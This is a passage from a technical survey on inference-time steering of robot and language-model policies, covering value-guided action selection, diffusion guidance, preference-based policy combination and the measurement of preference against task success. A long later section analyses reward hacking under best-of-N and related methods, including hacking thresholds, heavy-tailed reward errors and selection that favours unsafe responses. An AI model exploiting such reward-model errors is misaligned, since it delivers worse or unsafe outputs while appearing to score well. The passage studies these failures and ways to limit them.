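| Mushroom in pot | 30% | 55% |
| Sushi in pot | 10% | 30% |
| Spoon in pot | 25% | 40% |
| Average | 24% | 44% |

With 120 trials per system, a gap of 20 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. V-GPS helped most with timing. The base policy often let go of the mushroom before it reached the cloth, while the value function gave higher scores to keeping the gripper closed until then.

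In simulation, the same value function raised the average success rate of each of five policies on six tasks with a WidowX arm and a Google robot. The gains were mostly small: from 27% to 34% for Octo-small, 17% to 18% for Octo-base, 12% to 14% for RT-1-X and 24% to 27% for OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters. Octo-small-1.5 rose from 2% to 18%. Nakamoto and colleagues tried several values of K and T and reported the best result for each policy, and this selection could account for a gain of one or two points.

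Their control experiments used a simulated task in which the arm must lift an eggplant over a wall into a basket. Octo-small succeeded 49% of the time, both on its own and when the system chose among its proposals at random. Success rose to 84% when the value function chose among them. When the proposals came from a random policy instead, success was zero because the value function had no sensible action to pick.

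Drawing more candidate actions did not always help. With 100 candidates instead of 50, success on the eggplant task fell from 84% to 63%. With a value function trained by another method, IQL, success peaked at 59% with 10 candidates and fell to 35% with 100, worse than with no steering. Nakamoto and colleagues attribute the IQL decline to exploitation of the value function. This risk is greater than in a single best-of-N choice because the arm chooses repeatedly, making 50 choices in ten seconds at a rate of five per second.

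V-GPS adds little computation because its value function has only 25.6 million parameters. With Octo-small, choosing among 50 actions took 120 milliseconds, compared with 75 milliseconds for the base policy alone. That is fast enough for the WidowX arm, which needs a new action every 200 milliseconds.

Nakamoto and colleagues report only task success, and their value function predicts success at the task the robot was already attempting. Their results therefore show better task performance but do not show a trade-off between task performance and any other preference.

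### Larger verifiers and the cost of delay

RoboMonkey replaces the small value function with a 7-billion-parameter verifier. To train it, Kwok and colleagues sampled actions from a policy in situations where they knew what a human expert had done, and labelled whichever of two actions was closer to the expert's as the better one. This gave them 20 million comparisons without human annotators. They trained the verifier on these with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss, but its "preferences" only measure closeness to a demonstration.

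RoboMonkey draws a few actions from the policy, a vision-language-action model (VLA), fits a normal distribution to their positions and rotations, and draws further candidates from that distribution. A majority vote among the initial actions decides whether the gripper opens. Sampling from the distribution avoids many slow calls to the VLA, but it could fail when the initial actions split between different routes. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the normal distribution puts many candidates in the middle, where the obstacle is.

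On four real tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone and 30% for OpenVLA with V-GPS. Each system had only 40 trials, so the gap between 35% and 30% means little. In Kwok and colleagues' simulations, V-GPS also did worse than OpenVLA alone, although its developers had reported a small gain. RoboMonkey improved on OpenVLA by 9 percentage points in those simulations, to 47.5%. Like the V-GPS results, these figures measure only task success, so they can't show a trade-off with preference satisfaction.

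A perfect verifier, one that always picked the action closest to the expert's, would improve results much more. With such a verifier, drawing 10,000 samples cut OpenVLA's error by 59%, and even choosing among just over 100 random actions beat OpenVLA's single most likely one. In practice, the verifier's accuracy and the time available limit the improvement.

RoboMonkey needs about 650 milliseconds to sample and check 16 actions. In that time, an object on a conveyor belt moving at 10 centimetres a second would travel 6.5 centimetres. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit tasks that need fast control. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) steers a frozen VLA by rewriting its instructions during the task, which slows replanning to 3.6 times a second. Most of the added delay comes from generating the new instructions.

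One way to avoid the delay is to do the slow reasoning in advance. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), a vision-language model draws the expected path once, at the start of the task. The system then compares five candidate movements with that path in less than a millisecond and maintains a control rate of 15 times a second. But the path may no longer be right if someone moves the object.

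Re-ranking also works only if the policy's samples include a suitable action. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that re-ranking assumes a policy that can already generate a workable action but struggles to select it. If only 2% of a policy's samples open the drawer the user wants, a batch of 10 has no such sample about 82% of the time.

### Adding a gradient to a diffusion policy

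A diffusion policy makes it possible to steer an action while it is still taking shape. To train one, developers take a demonstrated movement, add a known amount of random noise, and teach a network to predict the noise. To produce a new movement, the policy

1. starts with pure noise in the form of a sequence of positions,
2. looks at the camera image and predicts how much of the sequence is noise,
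3. removes part of that noise, and
4. repeats the last two steps, typically 10 to 100 times, until a smooth movement remains.

Different starting noise can lead to different movements, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, so the policy represents a distribution over actions.

The predicted noise, with its sign reversed and suitably scaled, estimates the gradient of log p, which is the direction in which an action becomes more probable. The gradient of the tilted distribution is a simple sum:

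∇ log( p(a) · e^(β·r(a)) ) = ∇ log p(a) + β · ∇r(a)

A system can steer towards the product of policy and reward by adding the reward's gradient at each denoising step. This needs only one sample, and that sample can be one the base policy would rarely produce.

The sum is exact for finished actions but not for noisy ones. Suppose a policy's actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is −(a−4)²/2 with β = 1. After adding noise of variance 3, the noisy action is 0. The reward's gradient there is 4, seven times the correct push of 0.57, because much of the noisy action's position is noise that later steps will remove. The correct push depends on the average of e^(β·r) over all the clean actions that the noisy one might become, just as the exact value of unfinished text depends on its possible endings. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive such an exact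 term for a related kind of policy in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*. They argue that most existing guidance works on long chunks of movement and reacts too slowly to avoid a moving obstacle.

Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, take the gradient from a dynamics model, which predicts from the current camera image and a proposed movement what the scene will look like much later. The user supplies pictures of outcomes to reach or avoid. With z as the predicted scene and z⁺ and z⁻ as the wanted and unwanted pictures, all represented as lists of image features, the reward is

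r = log Σ e^(−‖z − z⁺‖²/σ) − log Σ e^(−‖z − z⁻‖²/σ)

The constant σ sets how quickly a picture's influence fades with distance. The closest wanted picture dominates the first sum, so the robot can satisfy the reward by reaching any one of the wanted outcomes. Du and Song train the dynamics model on both noisy and clean movements so it can handle the early denoising steps. Because of its training loss, the model still learns to predict an average, so when a noisy movement could lead to either of two drawers, it may predict a blend of both scenes.

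The DynaGuide experiments used CALVIN, a simulated desk with drawers, switches and movable blocks. On the desk's fixed parts, such as the drawers, the steered policy performed the requested behaviour 70% of the time, 8.7 times as often as the base policy. When the pictures specified the goal poorly, DynaGuide did 5.4 times as well as a policy trained to take a picture of the goal as input. On a real arm, it succeeded up to 80% of the time. These figures combine preference and performance. Going to the wrong drawer and fumbling the right one both count as failures, so the figures can't show how much steering reduces reliability.

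Strong steering does reduce task performance. Du and Song explain that a strong gradient can make a partly denoised movement unlike anything in the denoising network's training data. The network then predicts the noise wrongly, and the errors grow over the remaining steps, making the movement jerky or incoherent. They reduce the problem by repeating each denoising step several times, a technique from the study that measured this trade-off most directly.

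### Human steering and the trade-off with success

In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) steer frozen policies with live input from a person, who clicks on a point in the camera image, sketches a path or pushes the arm by hand. A simple formula turns a click or a sketch into a score, such as the negative distance between the planned path and the sketch. Because the method uses no learned preference model, errors in such a model can't cause any loss of performance, but the formulas can still misrepresent what the user meant. For example, the score for a click averages the distance over the whole movement, so it favours hovering at the point over reaching it and carrying on.

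They compared six ways to draw a movement:

- Random sampling ignores the person and serves as the baseline.
- Output perturbation overwrites the start of the movement with the person's input and lets the policy continue from there.
- Post-hoc ranking draws a batch of movements and keeps the one with the best score.
- Biased initialisation starts the denoising from a noisy copy of the person's input instead of pure noise.
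- Guided diffusion adds the score's gradient at each denoising step.
- Stochastic sampling also adds the gradient, but repeats the update several times at each noise level, with fresh noise each time, before moving to the next.

Wang and colleagues describe guided diffusion as approximating a weighted sum of policy and objective, and stochastic sampling as approximating their product. The term "weighted sum" is loose, since adding gradients of log-probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. The methods differ in how many steps they take at each noise level. Guided diffusion takes a single step, which leaves the sample out of equilibrium between the two gradients, while stochastic sampling repeats the step, forming a Markov chain that lets the sample settle close to the product.

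Wang and colleagues measure agreement with the user's intent as the share of movements that carry out the intended task or, when the user's input is a sketch, as the distance between the movement and the sketch. They measure distribution shift indirectly, by the share of movements that avoid collisions and complete a valid task, reasoning that a movement resembling the demonstrations should do both.

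The first test used a maze, with sketches that sometimes ran through walls. Both policies had learned only from paths without collisions. The figures for the diffusion policy are averages over all sampled paths:

| Strategy | Distance from sketch | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.28 | 1% |
| Output perturbation | 0.28 | 2% |
| Biased initialisation | 0.14 | 6% |
| Guided diffusion | 0.18 | 6% |
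| Stochastic sampling | 0.12 | 1% |

Ranking doesn't change the average path, but the best path in each batch of 32 was only 0.16 from the sketch, and collisions stayed at 1%. The other policy, ACT, produced nearly the same path every time, so the distance stayed at 0.26 even with ranking.

A block-stacking test shows how much the timing of guidance matters. A user in virtual reality sketched which block a simulated arm should pick up next.

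| Strategy | Intended block | Successful movement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc ranking | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Guided diffusion, all steps | 86% | 15% | 15% |
| Guided diffusion, first half of the steps | 83% | 84% | 67% |

Switching the guidance off halfway lowered agreement by 3 points and raised success from 15% to 84%. The early steps determine the rough shape of the movement, and therefore which block the arm goes to. After that, the base policy can fill in the details, while further guidance makes the arm follow the user's imprecise sketch.

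In the last test, which used a physical toy kitchen, users tried to make the arm switch from the skill it had started to another.

| Strategy | Intended skill | Successful movement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Guided diffusion | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Output perturbation | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Pushing the arm by hand got it to attempt the intended skill most often, but the arm completed that skill less often than with no steering. Stochastic sampling had the largest gain in the last column, 21 points, but it made the arm's attempts less likely to succeed. When the arm attempted the intended skill, it succeeded 77% of the time under stochastic sampling and 89% under random sampling. When it attempted a different skill, the success rates were 62% and 90%, so steering that failed to change the robot's choice could still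 disrupt its movement.

Wang and colleagues conclude that stochastic sampling gives the best trade-off, which fits the maze and kitchen results. But the kitchen test used guided diffusion at a weak setting throughout, because stronger settings produced incoherent movements. It did not include the version that stops halfway, which did very well with the blocks and needs less computation than stochastic sampling, which repeats every step. Wang and colleagues list the amount of computation that sampling needs as a limitation.

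Later methods keep the person in control but need less computation or less precise input. *RoboPrompt* (2026) turns sparse human input into a rough draft of the movement, adds noise to it and has the base policy remove the noise. More noise gives the policy more freedom to depart from the person's draft. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan, 2026) inserts the user's input directly among the tokens a VLA uses to encode its actions. The success rate rose from 10.0% to 72.5% on closing a drawer after putting an object in place, and from 16.7% to 93.8% on swapping objects. The paper measures only success, so it shows that a person can help a VLA finish a task, but not what happens when the person wants something that makes the task harder.

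### Combining two policies directly

A robot system can also multiply two generative policies without a separate reward model, as is done with tuned language models. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) treats steering as Bayesian updating, in which a preference changes a symbolic plan. If the user wants a can on the shelf, the system removes the step that puts the can in the bin and recomputes which of the policy's movements suit the revised plan.

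*PrefPI* combines a policy p, trained on successful attempts, with a policy p₊, trained on the attempts that a user liked best. It uses the same formula as DeRa:

π(τ) ∝ p(τ)^(1−w) · p₊(τ)^w

Here τ is a complete movement and w is the guidance strength. The system combines the two policies' predictions at each denoising step, which only approximates this product.

If the user keeps the best 40% of attempts, in the ideal case p₊ makes no movement more than 2.5 times as likely as before, which limits the divergence at w = 1 to log 2.5, or 0.92 nats. Behaviour that the policy almost never shows will therefore still be rare after one round. PrefPI repeats the cycle by collecting new attempts from the steered policy, asking the user to choose again and retraining both policies.

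### Both measures on vision-language-action models

PrefPI also reports some of the clearest 2026 figures for both preference satisfaction and task success on the same VLA, PI0.5. In simulation, the user preferred either faster work or a wider detour. After up to ten rounds of 40 attempts each, the robot worked 25–38% faster, lifted a bowl 65% higher and pushed a plate 106% farther in the preferred direction. In most experiments, success stayed above 90% during the early rounds, which produced about half of the total change in behavior. Stronger steering in later rounds lowered success by 20–30%.

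Task success fell less on a real arm that placed a cube on a plate, staying above 90% in most rounds for all three preferences tested. With 150 labelled attempts per preference, the average time fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds, and the height to which the arm lifted the cube rose from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres. Three more rounds raised the height only to 20.4 centimetres. The third preference, for throwing the cube, increased the distance about 4.5 times. PI0.5 had failed every attempt at this task until the researchers fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations, so these results come from a policy prepared for one simple task.

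These experiments don't isolate inference-time steering, because the weights change between rounds. Each round adds successful attempts to the training data, which may keep success high and so hide part of the drop that guidance causes. A cleaner test would fix both policies and vary only w.

Retraining the policy can also work better. *PrefPI* compares its method with FDPP, which learns a reward model from preferences and then fine-tunes the policy by reinforcement learning. When the preference was for a wider detour while reaching for an object, FDPP produced a larger detour and a higher success rate, but used about twice as many robot attempts. PrefPI did better on the other two preferences that required unfamiliar behaviour, which concerned speed and where a can ended up.

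*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains the preferences into the policy, and the user picks one by name at run time. On two new tasks, the policy followed the chosen preference 80% and 88% of the time before any training on those tasks, but it succeeded at them less often than it did after that training. A robot can apply a style of movement to a task it can't yet do reliably, which is a reason to report preference satisfaction and task success separately.

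## How reward hacking sets in as the reward gains weight

Stronger steering worsened results in several of the experiments described so far, including V-GPS on the eggplant task and best-of-N on school mathematics. A reward model that is accurate on most responses can still cause such losses, because steering favors the responses with the highest scores, and a response can score very high either because it is good or because the reward model greatly overrates it.

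### The winner's curse

When several bidders estimate the value of the same item at an auction, the highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated it. Economists call this the winner's curse. Best-of-N has the same problem, since the highest of many noisy scores is probably an overestimate.

Suppose that the gold reward and the reward model's error are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected gold reward of a response with a known proxy score:

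expected gold reward = proxy score · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so on average, half of a high score is luck. The best of 16 responses has an average proxy score of 2.50 and an average gold reward of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29.

The overestimate grows with N, but so does the gold reward. In this simple form of the winner's curse, results fall short of the estimate, but extra draws do no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, also uses "winner's curse" for the later fall in gold reward, but something else must contribute to that fall.

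Gao and colleagues attribute reward hacking mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. Mild selection then favours thorough answers, while strong selection favours answers that are far too long.

### A law for best-of-N

People's judgements are too expensive to collect at every steering strength, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a gold reward, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then used each proxy to steer a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and measured the gold reward.

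For best-of-N, the gain in gold reward over the base policy followed

R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient a is the initial return on steering, and b sets how quickly the losses grow. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. By the usual KL formula for best-of-N, that takes about 1,400 draws.

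| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Stopping at 100 draws gives up only 6% of the best possible gain and uses 93% less computation. However, the peak's position depends heavily on the quality of the reward model. Doubling b to 0.4 moves it from 1,400 draws to 12.

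Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to N = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a fit to existing data. Larger proxies had smaller values of b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from steering because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

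The main limitation is the artificial gold reward. Two reward models with the same architecture may share mistakes that people would notice. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also optimised the policy by reinforcement learning, and a different formula fitted the results:

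R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficients for reinforcement learning are not comparable with those for best-of-N. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward rose and fell at much larger KL divergences. Best-of-N stays close to the base policy because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, whereas training moves the policy a little further at every step, and some of that movement may be unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly two methods optimise.

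The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at the same proxy reward. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak gold reward.

A KL penalty during training didn't improve the gold reward at any given divergence. It raised the proxy reward, and otherwise acted like stopping training early. This is consistent with the theory of the tilted distribution, which guarantees the most proxy reward for a given divergence but nothing about gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend on their training settings.

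DPO and similar methods show the same kind of rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to them, using GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N law, fits with similar error, so it's unclear from these data which formula is right.

### The hacking threshold

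Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking for any method with a single strength setting, such as N. Raising the setting must increase both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if there is some value of the setting beyond which the average gold reward is always lower than it was at that value. They call this value the hacking threshold, and use it to mean the peak of the gold reward. (The printed definition takes the largest such value, but every setting past the peak also qualifies, so it should take the smallest.)

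Their toy example replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among the base policy's responses, from 0 to 1. The gold reward is proportional to u¹²(1−u) and has a maximum of 1. Quality is therefore highest at about the 92nd percentile, and the response with the very highest score is worthless. Under best-of-N, the average gold reward is proportional to

N / ((N + 12)(N + 13))

It rises from 0.19 with one draw to 0.68 with 12 or 13, then falls to 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000, while the proxy reward rises throughout.

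### Does the gold reward turn only once?

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem states that as steering gets stronger, the average gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. It makes these assumptions:

- The gold reward has an upper and a lower limit.
- Stronger steering favours higher scores consistently. For any two settings, the ratio of a response's probability under the stronger one to its probability under the weaker one must rise with its score.
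- The rate at which log-probability changes with the setting is also higher for responses with higher scores.

Best-of-N meets the conditions on steering when no scores tie, because the probability density at percentile u is N·u^(N−1). Best-of-Poisson and the tilted distribution meet them too, but the theorem does not cover soft best-of-N with a fixed number of draws.

Khalaf and colleagues identify four possible patterns from the relationship between quality and score at the two ends of the scale:

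| Pattern | Among the lowest scores | Among the highest scores | Effect of stronger steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Quality rises with score | Quality rises with score | Gold reward keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | Quality rises with score | Quality falls with score | Gold reward rises, then falls |
| "Reward grokking" | Quality falls with score | Quality rises with score | Gold reward falls, then rises |
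| Immediate decline | Quality falls with score | Quality falls with score | Gold reward keeps falling |

Hacking is only one of the four patterns, despite the theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". With a good enough reward model, the gold reward may never fall. Even so, the stronger reading, that hacking always occurs, has spread. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall of the gold reward as inevitable for a broad class of methods.

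The theorem is also false as stated. Suppose that the gold reward is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which meets every assumption. Under best-of-N, the average of u^k is N/(N + k), so the average gold reward is

N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 10) + N/(N + 100)

This peaks at 0.55 with 4 draws, drops to 0.45 with 26, and climbs to 0.92 with 1,000. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss most of the possible gain. The proof goes wrong where it applies a result about averaging a fixed function to a function that changes with N.

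For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if the gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This assumption is plausible for many reward models, but a developer would have to check it.

Even then, the table can predict hacking in cases where the average gold reward never rises. This happens if quality rises up to the 10th percentile and then falls steadily back to zero, because best-of-2 already has a lower average gold reward than a single draw (0.37 instead of 0.50).

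### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N has two settings, the number of draws and the reward weight. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method with only one, μ:

1. Draw a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and add 1.
2. Draw that many responses from the base policy.
3. Return the one with the highest proxy reward.

The method draws μ + 1 responses on average, and μ does not have to be a whole number. The chance that all the extra draws score below percentile u is e^(−μ(1−u)), an exponential function of u. The probability density of the chosen response's percentile is therefore also nearly exponential, as it is under the tilted distribution:

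(1 + μu) · e^(−μ(1−u))

If rewards are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson has at most 0.007 nats more divergence than the tilted distribution with the same average reward. Real scores are rarely uniform, so the result usually applies to their percentiles instead. Tilting by percentile ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so it can produce a very different distribution from tilting by the scores themselves.

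Ordinary best-of-N is already close to the optimum under the same assumption. Its extra divergence peaks at about 0.023 nats at N = 3 and falls to 0.002 nats at N = 16. Best-of-Poisson's practical advantage is therefore finer control over the strength of optimization. It gives no protection against reward hacking by itself, because it approximates the optimal policy for the proxy reward.

### Finding the threshold with HedgeTune

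HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the setting at which a little more steering would neither raise nor lower the average gold reward. It works as follows:

1. Collect a set of responses and give each one a proxy score and a gold score.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. Calculate how fast the average gold reward changes as the steering gets stronger.
4. Find the setting where that rate is zero.

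For best-of-N, the last step solves

∫ r(u) · (1 + N·log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

where r(u) is the gold reward at percentile u. In the toy example the solution is N = 12.5, which is right, since 12 and 13 draws do equally well.

HedgeTune needs gold scores but not the base policy's probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting the scores once, from a language-model judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every response. The quality of the threshold therefore depends on how well the judge or reward model substitutes for the gold reward.

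A developer who has the gold scores can also find the best N without solving an equation. They could estimate the average gold reward at each N from subsets of a single pool of scored responses, as Gao and colleagues did, and choose the N with the highest average. This would also reveal any second turning point, whereas solving for where the rate of change is zero could give the N at the bottom of a dip.

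Khalaf and colleagues' first experiment used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They made the proxy equal to the gold reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed the relationship. They measured the chance that the chosen summary's gold reward would beat a random summary's by at least 10%. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-N at its tuned strength improved this measure by about 10% over best-of-N from about 50 draws onwards. The reversal should start to matter at roughly that point, since 50 draws have a 92% chance of including at least one summary from the top 5%.

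In the second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies of 44 million parameters to imitate AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, either with correct labels or with 25% of the labels wrong. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

Reward hacking was more pronounced with wrong labels and with less training data, but it did not always occur. In some runs the gold reward fell from the start, so the unsteered policy was best. In others it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large N. Where hacking occurred, tuned soft best-of-N matched the best result of ordinary best-of-N and stayed near it as N grew. The proxies were tiny by current standards, so these results show that tuning can work, but not how much it would help a modern system.

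Robots are a harder test because a safety score and a task score can each be wrong in different ways. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that as N grows, selection increasingly favours actions with overestimated scores. It tests soft best-of-N at four strengths, with 75 candidate actions in each of 60 cases. No single strength was best for both safety and task success under every type of error, so the paper describes the benefit as modest.

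### When reward errors have heavy tails

A limit on KL divergence is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly with its size than any exponential function does.

Suppose that the base policy's responses have a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t², mostly because of errors in the reward model. A new policy raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise copies the base policy, which adds at least 10 points to the average proxy reward. With t = 1,000, the new policy gives such a response 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.08 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats, but the average proxy reward still rises by at least 10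 points. Almost all responses are the same as before, so the gold reward barely changes.

If the probability of scoring above t were e^(−t) instead, the new policy would need a KL divergence of about 9.9 nats to gain 10 points at t = 1,000. A KL limit works much better here because extreme scores are so rare that making them common takes a large divergence.

A heavy upper tail in the reward r also makes the tilted distribution undefined for every positive β, because its normalising constant, the average of e^(β·r), is infinite. Real reward models have a highest possible score, so the tilted distribution exists for them, but it may put most of its probability on a few extreme responses.

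Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, but heavy-tailed errors in those scores still affect which response ranks first. Kwa and colleagues analyse a closely related rule that accepts only responses scoring above a threshold. They assume that errors are independent of quality. As the threshold rises, the average gold reward returns to that of the base policy if the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. It grows without limit if the errors have a light enough tail, such as that of a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit.

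In this theory, the worst outcome is that quality returns to the base policy's level. Quality can fall below that level only if errors favour bad responses. Real errors probably depend on quality, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, so light tails alone don't guarantee a good result.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. Both results suggest light tails, but they are only indirect evidence about the errors in the score because they measure the tail of the whole score.

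Later work compares the tails of the score distributions for good and bad responses. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-N can keep improving under heavy-tailed scores if correct answers dominate the extreme scores. Hacking appeared on only some of its datasets. The method in *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adapts to the tail, selecting more cautiously when it is heavy.

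A simulation in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) shows how rare unsafe responses can become almost the only ones selected as the number of draws grows. Safe responses make up 39% of the total and have a gold reward of 0.8. Another 1% are unsafe but pass the safety filter, and have a gold reward of 0.2. The filter correctly rejects the rest. The reward model's overestimates have a heavier tail for the unsafe responses that pass than for the safe ones. With one draw, about 2% of selected responses are unsafe. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% are unsafe, and the average gold reward falls from 0.786 to 0.200.

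Standard tests of a reward model could easily miss this weakness. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that developers usually grade reward models on measures such as accuracy and calibration, while best-of-N depends on a tiny share of the responses. At N = 1,000, the chosen response is in the top 0.1% on average. A test set of 10,000 responses contains only ten such responses, so finding a hacking threshold at large N requires many gold labels for very high-scoring responses.

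### Do newer reward models delay the turning point?

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. The gold reward came from a Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The evaluation used 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts.

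The highest gold reward that best-of-N could reach grew very slowly, roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by about 40%, and doubling the largest dataset would add less than 3%. The results were similar with the tilted distribution instead of best-of-N, and with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

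For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. The larger proxies gave better evidence for the square root. The "peak" is only the best result up to N = 8,192, so a proxy might have done better with more draws.

Aouad and colleagues' theory also suggests that the divergence budget, which limits how far to steer, should grow in step with log M. Since best-of-N's divergence grows with log N, ten times as many comparisons would then support about ten times as many draws before hacking sets in. If so, training the reward model on more comparisons would delay the turning point considerably but raise the peak only a little. The fits measure the height of the peak, not the N at which it occurs, so they support this prediction only indirectly.

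Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies have a smaller b, and Khalaf and colleagues saw milder hacking with more training data. These results also suggest that newer reward models may be more robust. But none of these experiments compares an older reward model with a newer one on the same policy and gold reward. They vary size, data or label noise, so they can't show whether newer models are more robust for any other reason.

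The problem still occurs with newer models, as best-of-N's decline in the QAlign experiment showed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also describes best-of-N succeeding at first but later finding unusual responses that the reward model misjudges.

A developer can also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b·d·log k to the final gold reward. Each doubling of the number of rounds would therefore add the same amount.

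## Methods that allow for an unreliable reward model

A developer who can't improve the reward model can still change how the system uses its scores. They can limit how much a high score changes the policy, favour responses typical of the base policy, or use questions with known answers to decide how much weight to give the scores. Each approach requires some prior knowledge of how the reward model goes wrong.

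### How much a reward error can cost

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much gold reward an inference-time method may have to give up when its reward model is imperfect. They measure the loss against a comparison policy π*, such as one that always answers correctly. The loss depends on two quantities. One is the reward error, which is the average squared difference between the proxy reward r and the gold reward r* over responses from the base policy:

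ε² = E_p[(r(y) − r*(y))²]

The other is a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often the comparison policy gives its responses than the base policy does:

C = E_π*[π*(y) / p(y)]

A larger coefficient means worse coverage. Suppose the base policy answers correctly one time in 16, and the comparison policy gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions. Each correct answer is then 16 times as likely under the comparison policy, so C is 16.

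Huang and colleagues prove that for any C of at least 16 there are problems on which every method falls short of the comparison policy by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

With C = 16 and ε = 0.1, the square root is 0.4 and the loss is 0.1. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no method can guarantee a loss below a tenth of that range, however many responses it samples.

This happens because the average error can be small even when the error is large on the responses that matter. A proxy could be exactly right on 15 of every 16 base responses and wrong by 0.4 on the other, and its average squared error would still be 0.4²/16 = 0.01. If the comparison policy relies on those badly scored responses, sampling more of them doesn't help, because their scores stay wrong.

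The bound describes the worst case, and many real tasks will be easier. Squared error also counts harmless mistakes, such as a constant added to every score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure of error might give tighter bounds.

### When tuned best-of-N is optimal

Best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was under the base policy. It follows that the proxy's average error on the chosen response is at most √(N·ε²), which at ε = 0.1 is 0.4 for 16 draws and 1 for 100. Too few draws cause a different loss, because the batch may not contain a good response. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee adds the two losses:

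loss ≤ C/N + √(N·ε²)

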